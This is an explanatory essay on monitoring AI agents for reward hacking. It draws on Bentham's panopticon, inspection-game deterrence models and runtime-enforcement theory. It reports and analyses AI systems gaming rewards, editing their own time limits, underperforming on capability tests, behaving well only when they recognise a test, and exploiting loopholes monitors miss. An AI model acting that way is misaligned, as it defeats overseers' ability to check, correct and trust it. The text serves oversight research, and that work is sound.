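# Monitoring AI agents to check that they play the game they were given and do not exploit its loopholes

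## Bentham's inspection house, designed games and loopholes

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, reading and writing files, calling other programs and sending messages. Whoever sets the task also designs a kind of game, with rules, moves open to the agent, and a measure of success, such as a score or a passed test, that serves as the reward. Agents sometimes get the reward in ways nobody intended. A monitor is a person, program or another model that reads what the agent did and judges whether it played the game as its designer intended.

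Closely reading everything an agent does is slow and expensive. An alternative is to keep every move open to inspection but give the agent no way to tell when an inspection is happening, in the hope that occasional checks will work nearly as well as constant ones. The model for this is the panopticon, a prison design from the 1780s.

### The inspection house

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, set out the design in *Panopticon; or the Inspection-House*, a series of letters that he wrote in 1787 while visiting his brother Samuel in Russia and published in 1791. Samuel had invented the building, and Jeremy thought it would suit prisons, factories, hospitals and schools. Ideally, he wrote, the inspector would watch every person at every instant. Since that is impossible, the next best thing is for each person to have reason, at every instant, to believe he is being watched,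 and no way to assure himself that he isn't.

Much of the architecture serves the last part of that sentence. The building is a ring of cells around a central lodge, with an empty space between. Each cell has a window in the outer wall and an open iron grating on the inner side, so the inspector can see into a lit room. Blinds cover the lodge's windows, and Bentham divided its interior with partitions and staggered the openings to keep light from passing straight through and revealing whether anyone was inside. He also proposed a tin speaking tube from each cell to the lodge, partly so that prisoners could not tell when the inspector was busy with someone else. He calculated that a building 100 feet across with four storeys of cells would hold 192 people, and he expected one person to be able to inspect more inmates than any single house had ever held.

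Bentham called the prisoner's feeling of being under inspection "perhaps the most important point", but he also wanted each man to be under actual inspection for as much of the time as possible. One reason is that the inspector needs to know that the discipline works. Another is that the more likely it is that someone is watching at a given moment, the more strongly the prisoner believes it. Even a man who is bad at calculating will try a slight transgression, then a bigger one if the first succeeds, and so learn "the difference between a loose inspection and a strict one". On this account, the possibility of inspection provides most of the deterrence only if there is also a good deal of actual inspection. An AI agent that learns by trial and error, playing the same game over and over, is well placed to test how strictly it is monitored in the same way.

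Bentham's design also let people inspect the inspectors. The head keeper can watch his subordinates from his lodge as easily as he watches the prisoners, and magistrates can check on the keeper. In an ordinary gaol of 900 cells, a visiting magistrate opens one door at a time, while the staff tidy the worst of the other cells and coach the people inside. In the inspection house, he can see everything at once from the lodge. Bentham would also have admitted the general public, "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world", whatever their reasons for coming. AI monitors need checking too, since a monitor that is itself a model can make mistakes.

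Jeremy Bentham based all of these arguments on the building's plan, with no inmates to observe. War stopped Samuel's building in Russia, and the British government eventually rejected Jeremy's prison.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault (1977), in *Discipline & Punish*, took the panopticon as a diagram of how modern institutions exercise power. Power there is "visible and unverifiable" because the prisoner can always see the tower but never knows whether anyone is watching from it. He comes to police himself, so surveillance has permanent effects even though the watching is intermittent. Foucault went further than Bentham, who wanted the inspector at his post, and argued that perfect power tends to make its own exercise unnecessary. The prisoner will only police himself if he knows about the tower and has something to lose. Experiments are needed to find out whether either condition holds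 for an AI agent.

### The designed game and the implemented game

A prison inspector knows misconduct when he sees it, because a prisoner has no legitimate reason to file through an iron bar. The designer of an agent's task is often in a worse position, because he may not have worked out everything that would count as misconduct.

The designed game consists of the rules, permitted moves and rewards as the designer meant them. The implemented game is everything the agent can do, and get reward for, in the environment as built. People playing a game fill in the unstated rules from common sense. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, points out that only the implemented constraints hold an agent back. A loophole is a way to gain reward in the implemented game that the designer did not mean to allow. Reward hacking is using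 a loophole to gain high reward without doing the intended task.

In a small invented game, a program picks a five-letter word for the agent to guess. After each guess, the program shows which letters are in the right place and gives one point for each. Entering the correct word ends the game. The agent works through a command line and has a folder of files, which it needs for its notes. The instructions allow at most six guesses, all five-letter words, and forbid opening the file that holds the answer. The designer wants the agent to find the word in as few guesses as possible.

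Real test environments look much like this. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds a file system to TextArena, an open-source collection of text games for language models. It hides the solution among the files in 13 single-player environments and puts a bug in the source code of five. The software raises a flag when the agent reads the solution or exploits the bug. Experimenters add planted loopholes like these so that they can record with certainty when an agent uses them.

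Agents can leave the designed game in three ways, and they pose quite different problems for a monitor.

The plainest way to cheat is to break a stated rule, as when the agent in the word game opens the answer file. Dharna and colleagues give a real example from The AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments. Its developers had limited each run to two hours. When one experiment ran over, the system changed the limit to four hours instead of speeding up its code. A monitor can catch this if it has the rule and access to the edit.

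An agent can also exploit a flaw without breaking any stated rule. Suppose it has worked out the word by its third guess. If it enters the word, it scores five points and the game ends. If it instead enters near misses with four letters right on guesses three, four and five, and the word on guess six, it scores 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 17. In 2016, researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the in-game score as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20 percent above human players. A monitor that only compares moves with rules would miss such exploits, because every move is legal.

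Other loopholes use moves that the designer never modelled. The word-game agent might use the command line to start a second copy of the game with the same random seed (the number that determines which word the program picks), lose there on purpose, read the answer that the program prints at the end, and enter it in the first copy. The designer could have found the scoring flaw by working through the rules on paper, but studying the scoring rule would not have revealed this move. The clearest example in Dharna and colleagues' collection comes from Bird and Layzell, who in 2002 used an evolutionary algorithm to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, out of parts that did not include capacitors. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly by a method that no list of forbidden moves would have included. It was a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers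 in the laboratory, and those signals stayed stable just long enough to satisfy the test.

Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking differently, into flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment, because this helps a designer see what to repair. They call the boundary between the two fuzzy, and the three-way division has fuzzy boundaries too. If the designer forgets to forbid reading the answer file, an agent that reads it no longer breaks a rule, although it does the same thing. The three-way division is based on what the designer wrote down or thought of, which is what a monitor has to work from.

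Thinking of more loopholes beforehand helps, up to a point. One research task in NetHack, an old dungeon game, asks the agent to descend several levels and find a character called the Oracle. An agent reached a 40 percent success rate, far better than expected. It stayed on the first level, ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, and waited until a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance, because the reward function checked only for that appearance. Earlier algorithms in the same environment had never found this loophole, and neither the designer nor a monitor's builder had listed it. A list that covers every loophole today's agents can find may miss some that a more capable agent would find.

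These stories show that all three kinds occur, but not how often, because Dharna and colleagues chose them for being surprising and could only choose from cases that somebody had noticed.

### The parts of a monitor

Anyone who builds a monitor has to settle what it sees, what it compares this with, when it looks, and what follows a flag.

If the monitor sees only the final score, each of the three word-game cheats passes for good play. Researchers who trained teams of agents to fight skirmishes in the strategy game StarCraft II made a similar mistake when they took rising rewards for progress. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run outside the area in which the training software controlled them, where the game's built-in AI took over and did the fighting. A monitor can instead be given the trace, which is the record of one run: observations, actions,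 tool calls, messages and, where available, the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. More material can also mislead. In a project that Dharna and colleagues describe, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled them by the skills they required. The first began adding comments that claimed skills the code did not need, and the second copied the claims into its labels. The researchers' remedy was to show the labeller the code without comments.

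Which loopholes a monitor can catch depends largely on what it compares the agent's play with. Written rules cover the answer file, and a list of known loopholes covers the points trick if somebody has noticed it. Only a description of what the designer wanted could cover the second copy of the game, and the monitor would have to use judgement to apply it. The monitor could instead compare each run with honest ones and flag whatever looks odd, but good play can look odd too. Such a monitor would have flagged the celebrated Move 37 that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which shocked Go players so much that they wondered whether the operator had made a mistake.

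Timing matters because some harm is hard to undo. A monitor that checks each command before execution can stop the agent from opening the answer file, but one that reads the trace afterwards can only void the score. The monitor may examine every run or only a sample. If it samples, nothing in the agent's surroundings should reveal which runs are sampled, just as Bentham's blinds were meant to keep inmates from seeing whether the inspector was watching.

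When the monitor flags a run, developers may stop it, send it to a human reviewer, cancel the reward or have the designer repair the game. They can also use the monitor's verdicts in training. This pushes the agent to stop cheating, but equally to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Evasion is a change in the agent's behavior that makes the monitor less likely to detect an ongoing violation.

Three rates describe how such a monitor performs. The inspection rate is the share of runs or actions that it examines. The detection rate is the share of examined violations that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of examined honest runs that it flags. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent plays 10,000 word games and cheats in 100 of them, and that the monitor examines a random fifth, with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. On average, it examines 2,000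 games, 20 of them dishonest, and flags 18 of the dishonest games and 99 of the 1,980 honest ones. The reviewer receives 117 flags, of which roughly 85 percent are false, while 82 cheats go unflagged. The chance that any single cheat is flagged is the inspection rate times the detection rate, here 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Evaluators can calculate a detection rate only if they know which runs contained a violation. They know this for loopholes they planted, but nobody knows how many runs exploited loopholes that weren't anticipated. Evaluators can therefore only assume that a high detection rate on planted loopholes also holds for unanticipated ones.

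The last property is legibility, which is how easily an overseer can tell from the trace what the agent did and why. It has no agreed unit. An agent that opens a file called "answer" is more legible than one that reads the same file through a single line in a long script.

### Two claims to test

The case for watching agents in Bentham's way depends on two claims. One is that agents behave when someone may be watching. An old experiment with evolving computer programs, which Dharna and colleagues retell, gives some reason for doubt. The researchers wanted to prevent the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so they tested each mutant in an isolated environment and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test environment's particular inputs, and to resume after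 the test. The programs had no notion of an inspector, and the test was recognisable, so the experiment had no equivalent of the blinds that hide Bentham's inspector. Whether agents behave when they cannot tell a test from the real thing is a separate and harder question.

The other claim, that a watcher would recognise a loophole on seeing one, does not always hold. In a 2017 experiment, people compared short video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clip in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. Their choices served as its reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object from the camera's angle. The judges watched it do this and rewarded it, until the researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

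## Theory of deterrence: how often an inspector has to look

Bentham wanted a good deal of actual inspection to back up the fear of inspection, but he never calculated how much. Economists and game theorists have since calculated how much is needed to deter burglary, fare dodging and violations of arms treaties. Their reasoning applies to an AI agent if the agent acts as though it weighs what it would gain from an exploit against what it might lose. That assumption is open to doubt, but we first consider what follows from it.

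### The deterrence condition

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. In his account, a person commits an offence if its expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources in other ways. Criminals have the same basic motivation as other people but different benefits and costs.

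Suppose an agent has found a loophole. Compared with honest play, using it gains the agent g if the monitor misses it and costs the agent F if the monitor catches it. With an inspection rate of q and a detection rate of d, the monitor catches any one exploit with probability qd. The agent's expected gain from the exploit is

(1 − qd) × g − qd × F.

Honest play is at least as good when this comes to zero or less, which rearranges to

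qd ≥ g / (g + F).

Avenhaus (2004) reaches the same condition in *Applications of Inspection Games* for a state that has signed a weapons treaty. The state complies if its chance of escaping detection is below 1 / (1 + gain/sanction).

With a gain of g = 1 and a penalty of F = 4, the probability of catching an exploit, qd, must reach 0.2 to deter the agent. A monitor that recognises half of the exploits it examines must examine 40 percent of runs. One that recognises only a tenth cannot deter the agent even if it examines every run, because qd is then only 0.1. Raising F to 19 lowers the threshold to 0.05, which this weaker monitor can reach by examining half of the runs.

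| Detection rate d | Lowest sufficient inspection rate, F = 4 | Lowest sufficient inspection rate, F = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.1 | none is enough | 50% |
| 0.04 | none is enough | none is enough |

With a penalty of F = 4 and a detection rate of d = 0.9, the designer can skip inspecting almost four runs in five, but with d = 0.2 he can't skip any. Random checks save money only if the inspector can recognise the violation. If the inspector never recognises a particular exploit, d is zero, and neither more inspections nor a heavier penalty will deter it.

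An average detection rate can hide this problem. Suppose a monitor for the word game flags 90 percent of the runs in which the agent opens the answer file, but only 10 percent of those in which it enters near misses to collect points. On a test with equal numbers of both, its detection rate is 50 percent. If each trick is worth g = 1 and the penalty is 4, inspecting 40 percent of runs then looks sufficient. But for near misses, qd is only 0.04, so the expected gain is 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 4 = 0.8. An agent that maximizes its expected gain will enter near misses and leave the answer file alone, so the monitor's detection rate in use will be 10 percent.

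Heavy penalties look like a cheap substitute for inspection. Becker pointed out that convicting a larger share of offenders costs more in police and courts, and on the formula above a penalty of 199 would let a monitor with d = 0.5 examine just one run in a hundred. False alarms are one reason for caution. Avenhaus includes them in his treaty model, where they make honesty less attractive because the honest party sometimes pays too. If a false alarm costs an honest agent the full F, and the false-alarm rate is a, the condition becomes

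q × [d(g + F) − aF] ≥ g.

With d = 0.5, F = 4 and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the necessary inspection rate rises from 40 to about 43 percent. This increase is small, but it grows as the monitor gets worse at telling honest runs from dishonest ones. If the monitor flags both equally often, the agent can't lower its risk of being penalized by playing honestly, so no penalty will deter it.

### Why some cheating persists

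The calculation so far assumes a fixed inspection rate. In practice, inspections cost money, and whoever pays for them may cut back when the inspections find nothing.

Let an inspection cost c, let d be the chance that it catches an exploit, and let each catch save the designer L. If the agent uses the loophole in a share x of runs, an inspection saves x × d × L on average and is worth making only if that exceeds c. If the agent always plays honestly, the inspector finds nothing and stops looking. The agent can then use the loophole without risk and starts doing so. The inspector comes back and the agent returns to honest play, so no fixed choice by either side is stable.

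Game theorists look in such cases for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by departing alone. Here both sides have to randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. The agent is indifferent when qd equals g / (g + F). The inspector is indifferent when exploits occur at the rate

x = c / (dL).

With c = 1, L = 50 and d = 0.5, that rate is 4 percent. If g = 1 and F = 4, the inspector examines 40 percent of runs. Over 10,000 runs, the agent uses the loophole about 400 times. The inspector examines 4,000 of those runs and catches about 80 of the exploits.

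Oddly, the exploit rate does not depend on the penalty F. Raising F from 4 to 19 would let the inspector check 10 percent of runs instead of 40 percent, but the agent would still exploit the loophole in 4 percent of all runs. Better detection would lower that rate, to 2 percent if the monitor recognised every exploit it examined.

Avenhaus works through a similar game for ticket inspections on public transport in Munich, where the city treasurer had complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In the model, the transport association should check passengers at a rate equal to the fare divided by the fine. Passengers then dodge the fare at a rate equal to the cost of a check divided by the fine, and the income from fines exactly covers the cost of checking. A higher fine does reduce cheating in this game, because the inspector's employer collects it. The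 real inspection rate was close to the model's, so it did not explain the loss. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

The designer can do better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. Suppose the designer fixes the rate at just over 40 percent and can't change it later, and the agent knows this. Every exploit then has a negative expected value for the agent, so it plays honestly. The designer loses about 0.4 per run to inspections and nothing to exploits. In the equilibrium without commitment, the designer loses 2 per run to inspections and missed exploits together. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) use the term leadership for an inspector announcing a strategy and committing to it.

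When an inspection schedule works, the inspector has a reason to abandon it. He examines 40 percent of runs every month, finds only honest play, and could save the whole cost this month by not looking. If the agent expects him to give in, announcing the schedule will not deter it. Building random selection into the program that runs the monitor may help, although somebody can usually change the program. A fixed number of inspections creates another weakness. In a talk abstract on the website of MS2Discovery, a research institute, von Stengel describes how an inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to his strategy, but only as long as inspections remain. An agent that could count inspections would know when the last one had passed.

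Even a designer who can commit may decide to let some cheating go. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, given that enforcement uses up resources. In the example, full deterrence costs 0.4 per run, so it isn't worthwhile for a loophole that loses the designer only 0.3 each time an agent exploits it. The designer could still look for an easy fix to the game.

Economists also propose paying by results, which doesn't require inspection. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a mine owner who can't see whether a miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one in three to two in three. A bonus of $100 for a find makes the effort worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner can't fake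 gold. An AI agent that exploits a loophole in effect fakes the result it is rewarded for, so paying by results gives it a reason to look for loopholes. For systems in which one AI agent delegates work to others, Rauba and colleagues also doubt that letting the supervisor watch its subordinates is an easy solution, because this assumes that the supervisor can easily verify their work and that they have no incentive to distort what they reveal.

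### An agent that cannot tell a test from the real task

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) formally models an AI agent that can't tell whether its current task is a test, much as the prisoner in Bentham's panopticon can't tell whether anyone is in the inspector's lodge.

In the model, a developer has an agent that either shares the developer's aims (aligned) or has conflicting ones (misaligned). The developer runs N tests and then decides whether to deploy the agent on a real task of the same kind. In each test and on the real task, the agent takes either a good action, which the developer prefers, or a bad one. Only the real task affects either side's payoff. The misaligned agent gets R if it takes the bad action there, −1 if it takes the good one, and 0 if it is never deployed. The developer can punish the agent only by not deploying it. Tests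 are useless if the agent can recognise them, because a misaligned agent will then take the good action in every test and the bad action on the real task.

Imperfect recall is the game theorists' term for a player who forgets earlier moves. A developer can bring it about by resetting the agent to the same state before every task, or by running identical copies side by side. With no memory and no other clue, the agent has to settle on one probability p of taking the good action and use it everywhere. If the developer deploys only an agent that takes the good action in all N tests, the misaligned agent's expected payoff is

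p^N × [(1 − p) × R − p].

If p is 0, the agent never reaches deployment. If p is 1, it always does, but then takes the action it likes least. Its best choice lies in between, at

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

If R = 1 and there is one test, p is 0.25, so the misaligned agent passes a quarter of the time. With four tests, p rises to 0.4, but the chance of passing all four falls to 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 percent. Adding tests makes the agent behave better in each test but also makes the developer more likely to catch it.

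Chen and colleagues call catching misaligned agents "screening" and improving their behaviour "disciplining". Their main result is that a developer who commits to a number of tests and a deployment rule can get arbitrarily close to the best attainable outcome by running enough tests. That outcome depends on R and on G, the value of a good action to the developer when the harm from a bad one is set at 1. If R is at most 1/G, the developer does best by screening out nearly every misaligned agent. If R is greater, the developer does better by deploying misaligned agents too, under a rule that tolerates a certain share of bad actions in the tests. These agents then take the good action in deployment with a probability close to R/(R + 1).

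Without commitment, screening still works on an agent that forgets but fails on one that remembers, even if the developer varies the number of tests at random. An agent that remembers can count the tests, so it takes the bad action on the task after the last possible test, which it knows must be real. A developer who foresees this learns nothing from a clean record and can do no better than decide based on their initial suspicions.

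Language-model agents often start each task with no memory of the last, so the assumption is less strange for them than for people. An agent that keeps notes in a folder, like the one in the word game, would violate the assumption unless the developer cleared the folder between runs. Chen and colleagues relax the model somewhat by letting the agent see clues about where it is. Screening still works if every clue the agent could see also appears in tests with some minimum probability. The developer must also be able to simulate the task convincingly and judge whether the agent did it well. Chen and colleagues doubt that either will always be possible for long, economically valuable tasks.

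*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a misaligned assistant would plant security flaws. If it planted them in a fixed 1 percent of tasks, finding no flaws in any of the tests would lower the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

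A clean record is weaker evidence of alignment if the assistant adjusts how often it plants flaws to the tests. Suppose it can't tell tests from real use and values honest work in deployment no more than not being deployed. It then does best to plant a flaw in about one task in a thousand, which gives it a 37 percent chance of passing every test. If it passes, it plants about ten flaws in real use. By the same arithmetic, a clean record now lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50 to about 27 percent. The tests still help, because they catch the assistant more often than not and lead it to plant fewer flaws when they miss it.

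Clues about the setting can remove even this benefit. Kovařík and colleagues consider an agent that sometimes sees a "smoking gun", something that could appear only in a test or only in deployment. If deployment usually contains one, the agent can treat its absence as a sign of a test, behave well, and wait. More tests then make no difference. If tests usually contain one and deployment rarely does, the agent takes its absence as a sign of deployment and misbehaves, so a test that happens to lack the smoking gun can catch it. The dangerous differences for a test builder are therefore the things that real tasks contain and tests never do.

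Kovařík and colleagues also add a third option, called "pretend", to the choice between honest work and detectable misconduct. The evaluator can't tell pretending from honest work, and a misaligned agent gains more from pretending, so it never works honestly when it has this option. In the deterrence condition, pretending has a detection rate of zero, and hiding the inspector doesn't help.

### What counts as a penalty for an AI system

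When caught, a fare dodger loses money and a prisoner loses comfort or time. For an agent in training, the obvious penalty is a lower reward. The designer might cancel the score whenever the monitor flags a run, but this deters less than it seems to.

In the word game, the points trick earns 17 points and entering the word at once earns 5, so the exploit gains 12. If the designer cancels the 17 points, the agent loses only the 5 it would have earned by playing honestly, so F is 5, and qd has to reach 12/17, or about 0.71. To lower the threshold to 0.2, the designer would have to subtract another 43 points. Cancellation is least effective against an agent that can't do the task honestly. It has no honest score to lose, so F is zero, and only certain detection would deter it.

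Once the agent is at work, the designer's control over what it is allowed to do next may also matter. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, distinguishes an agent's capability (the actions it can carry out) from its authorization (the actions the designer permits). A designer can grant or withdraw access to tools, communication channels, computing resources or deployment itself. In Tian's model, monitoring results can determine the agent's later permissions, and the prospect of those permissions affects how it acts now.

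In the deterrence condition, the penalty from losing permissions is F = δB, where B is the value of those permissions to the agent and δ is the weight it gives to the future. With B = 5 and δ = 0.8, F is 4, and the threshold for an exploit worth 1 is again 0.2. If δ is only 0.2, F falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 0.5. An agent whose conduct depends only on the reward for its current task has a δ of zero, so the loss of permissions won't deter it, though withdrawing network access still limits the damage it can do.

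Future permissions can motivate an agent even when it receives no current reward. In one of Tian's examples, two agents compete for a single later deployment, and each agent's chance of getting it rises with how far its performance exceeds the other's. Both put in effort, although they receive no reward for it at the time. The same incentive can also backfire. In another example, a developer restricts agents that score high on a capability evaluation, perhaps because they could do more harm. The agent values deployment, so it underperforms. Suppose its true capability is 1, deployment is worth 1 to it, δ is 0.9, and each extra point of revealed score lowers its chance of deployment by 0.5. The agent performs at 0.55 if the score always affects the decision, at 0.775 if the score counts half the time, and at its full capability if the score never counts. The monitor measures performance perfectly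 in all three cases, so the agent's performance differs only because the developer uses the score differently.

Tian assumes that the designer commits to the whole scheme at the start. But a developer who has withdrawn a useful agent's permissions will be tempted to restore them when there is work to do. If the agent's training or instructions have led it to expect this, F shrinks, and the developer has a problem similar to that of the inspector who can't keep to his schedule.

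### Agents that do not calculate

A more basic objection is that a trained system may never weigh expected penalties. A neural network can produce commands without making anything like a comparison of qd with g/(g + F), and it may contain nothing that corresponds to a "gain" or a "penalty".

Kovařík and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't depend on any claim about desires or understanding. The system only has to behave as if it reasoned strategically, and selection can produce such behaviour. Evolutionary game theory already models organisms this way. They don't have to choose anything, because conduct that brings more offspring becomes more common. Tian also allows the agent's payoffs to be read either as an objective induced by training or simply as a description of consistent choices.

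Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by making rewarded actions more frequent, can work in a similar way. If the reward includes the monitor's penalties, the average return from an exploit, compared with honest play, is (1 − qd) × g − qd × F, the same expression as before. When this is negative, training tends to make the exploit rarer, even if the agent cannot calculate the return.

The match is imperfect, because training responds only to penalties that actually occur. For an exploit with g = 1, a penalty of 49 with qd = 0.02 and a penalty of 4 with qd = 0.2 both just meet the deterrence condition. An agent that calculates expected payoffs would treat the two alike. But an agent that tries the exploit ten times has an 82 percent chance of never receiving the heavier penalty, compared with an 11 percent chance for the lighter one. By then, the unpunished exploit may have become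 a habit. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the probability of conviction affects crime more than changing the punishment. The ten-trial example gives a statistical reason to expect the same of a system that learns by trial and error.

Selection also ends with training, so penalizing a finished model does not change it unless the developer trains it again. During use, deterrence depends on habits that carry over from training or on the model responding to a warning in its instructions. Only experiments can show whether either happens in language models.

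Selection can also work against whoever builds the monitor. Kovařík and colleagues cite Vavilovian mimicry, in which a weed evolves to look like a crop. Farmers pull out the plants they recognise as weeds, and the ones they mistake for the crop survive to set seed. In the same way, penalties applied during training leave the agent with the exploits for which d is lowest.

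## Theory of limits: rules a monitor cannot check and moves nobody listed

The deterrence condition takes the detection rate as given. But for some rules, no monitor that watches a single run can tell a breach from honest play, because the two can leave identical traces. Computer security researchers have established which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. Economists have studied the related problem of how to set rewards and permissions for an agent that may have options the designer doesn't know about.

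### Rules a monitor can enforce during a run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that follow a program step by step and shut it down when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can observe only the steps so far, not what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

Schneider showed that a rule must meet three conditions for this kind of monitor to enforce it exactly. The monitor must be able to judge each run without looking at other runs. Once a partial run has broken the rule, it must be impossible for the program to undo the breach later. And every breach must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, and each requires that some particular bad thing never happens.

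The word game's limit of six guesses and its ban on opening the answer file are both safety properties. A seventh guess, for example, breaks the limit in a way that shows immediately and that no later move can undo. A monitor could also enforce "no guesses after opening the answer file" with very little memory. The monitor starts in the state "not opened", switches to "opened" when the agent reads the file, and ends the game if the agent then tries to guess. Schneider's example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, works the same way.

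"The agent must finish the game" is not a safety property. No partial run breaches it, because however long the agent has wasted time, it could still enter the word on its next move. The CoastRunners boat that circled a lagoon forever would never have broken a rule that it must eventually finish the race. The designer can instead allow at most 200 commands without a finish, which the monitor can enforce by stopping the agent at the limit. A limit in seconds may be impossible to enforce because, as Schneider points out, a monitor can't stop time. For example, if the designer needs an answer within ten minutes, shutting the agent down doesn't produce one.

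These limits apply to monitors that intervene by ending the run. A reviewer who reads the complete trace afterward can see whether the agent finished, and can cancel the score. A monitor that can block single actions or insert its own can enforce somewhat more than one that can only end the run.

Even a safety property is enforceable only if the monitor sees every relevant step and the agent can't tamper with the monitor. The AI Scientist, which extended its own time limit, could edit the code that was supposed to constrain it. Checking every step also adds a lot of overhead. Schneider suggests sending the monitor only the steps that would change its state, which in the word game are file reads and guesses. But an agent that corrupted this filter would evade the monitor.

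It is also hard to make the formal rule match what the designer meant. Schneider's ban on sending messages works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, including obscure ones deep inside the system. "Opening the answer file" must be defined just as carefully, because the agent might copy the whole folder and read the copy, or search every file on the machine for a line with five letters.

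### Rules that need several runs

The designer wants the agent to work out the answer and not copy it. Suppose the word is "stone". The agent guesses "slate" and learns that the first and last letters are right. It guesses "shone" and learns that only the "h" is wrong. "Stone" and "scone" both fit, and the agent enters "stone" and wins.

An honest player choosing at random between the two would produce this trace half the time, and an agent that already knew the answer could produce it every time by making two plausible guesses first. Knowing that the agent saw the answer may not help. If a search of its notes for earlier guesses also printed the answer file, the trace would show that the agent had the answer, but not whether its third guess depended on it.

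*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes rules like this from ordinary rules about traces, which sort traces one by one into allowed and forbidden. A hyperproperty is a rule about the whole set of traces that a system can produce. The paper's main example is noninterference, a secrecy rule under which the commands of users with access to secrets must not affect what other users see. A trace is acceptable only if the system could also have produced a matching trace without those commands. A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, since one slow run may be fine if the others are fast.

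The designer can therefore check a rule about information flow by comparing runs. Finkbeiner's *Temporal Hyperproperties* gives the example of comparing outputs from runs with different values of a secret input. In the word game, the designer could still score guesses against "stone" but write "scone" in the answer file for a second run. He would keep everything else the same, including the agent's random choices. If the agent now enters "scone" on its third guess, the file must have influenced it, which neither run could show alone. If the designer can't control the agent's random choices, he has to do many runs with each version of the file and compare how often the agent enters each word.

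Clarkson and Schneider generalise this method. They call a hyperproperty k-safety if every breach shows in a set of at most k partial runs. A checker can then treat k copies of the system as one larger system and run an ordinary safety check on it. In one of their examples, a secret is split into k shares, and the system must never reveal all of them across its runs. Similarly, an agent might save one letter of a reused answer in each of five games, so that each game looks harmless but the five together contain the word.

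A rule against copying has a great advantage over a ban on opening a file, because it covers any route by which the answer might reach the agent, including routes nobody has thought of. But the test covers fewer routes than the rule. Changing the answer file doesn't change the second copy of the game, which would still print "stone" when the agent lost. To test for every route, the designer would have to change the word everywhere except in the feedback on guesses, which requires knowing everywhere the agent could find it.

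Repeated runs also at least double the work of a test, and they require a task that can be reset, such as a word game rather than sending a real email. During real use, it takes less work to look for patterns across many different games. If an agent faces ten choices like the one between "stone" and "scone", it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right by honest guessing. The pattern would be much harder to detect in an agent that copies only occasionally.

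### Lists of forbidden and permitted moves

A designer who can't check what he cares about may settle for a list of moves. He can list forbidden moves and allow the rest, or list permitted moves and block the rest.

In the word game, a forbidden list might contain every known way of reading the answer file. A permitted list might contain three moves: entering a guess, reading the notes and writing to them. An honest agent might want to write a short script that searches a dictionary for words that fit the feedback so far. The designer hadn't thought of this but would be happy with it.

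| What the agent does | Forbidden list | Permitted list |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the answer file | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Starts a second copy of the game | Lets it through | Blocks it |
| Enters near misses to collect points | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Searches a dictionary with a script (honest) | Lets it through | Blocks it |

Nobody put starting a second copy on the forbidden list, so a monitor that relies on that list has a detection rate of zero for this exploit and cannot deter it. A permitted list blocks the second copy even if nobody thought of it, because it blocks every unlisted move. That also blocks the honest dictionary search. If, in 10,000 games, 100 agents tried to start a second copy and 1,000 tried to search a dictionary, about 91 percent of the blocked games would be honest.

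Schneider describes the general form of this trade-off. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule than necessary still enforces the original rule, but it may also forbid runs that were fine, and in the extreme case it forbids everything. The designer can make the permitted list less strict by letting the agent ask for exceptions, but somebody then has to judge each request. A request to "run a program" could mean a dictionary search or a second copy of the game.

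Neither list stops the points trick, because the trick consists entirely of guesses, which the game requires. A permitted list keeps out unknown moves, but it doesn't prevent an agent from using permitted moves for a purpose the designer didn't intend. To prevent that, the designer has to change the scoring or judge the pattern of play.

### Why a better score is not enough

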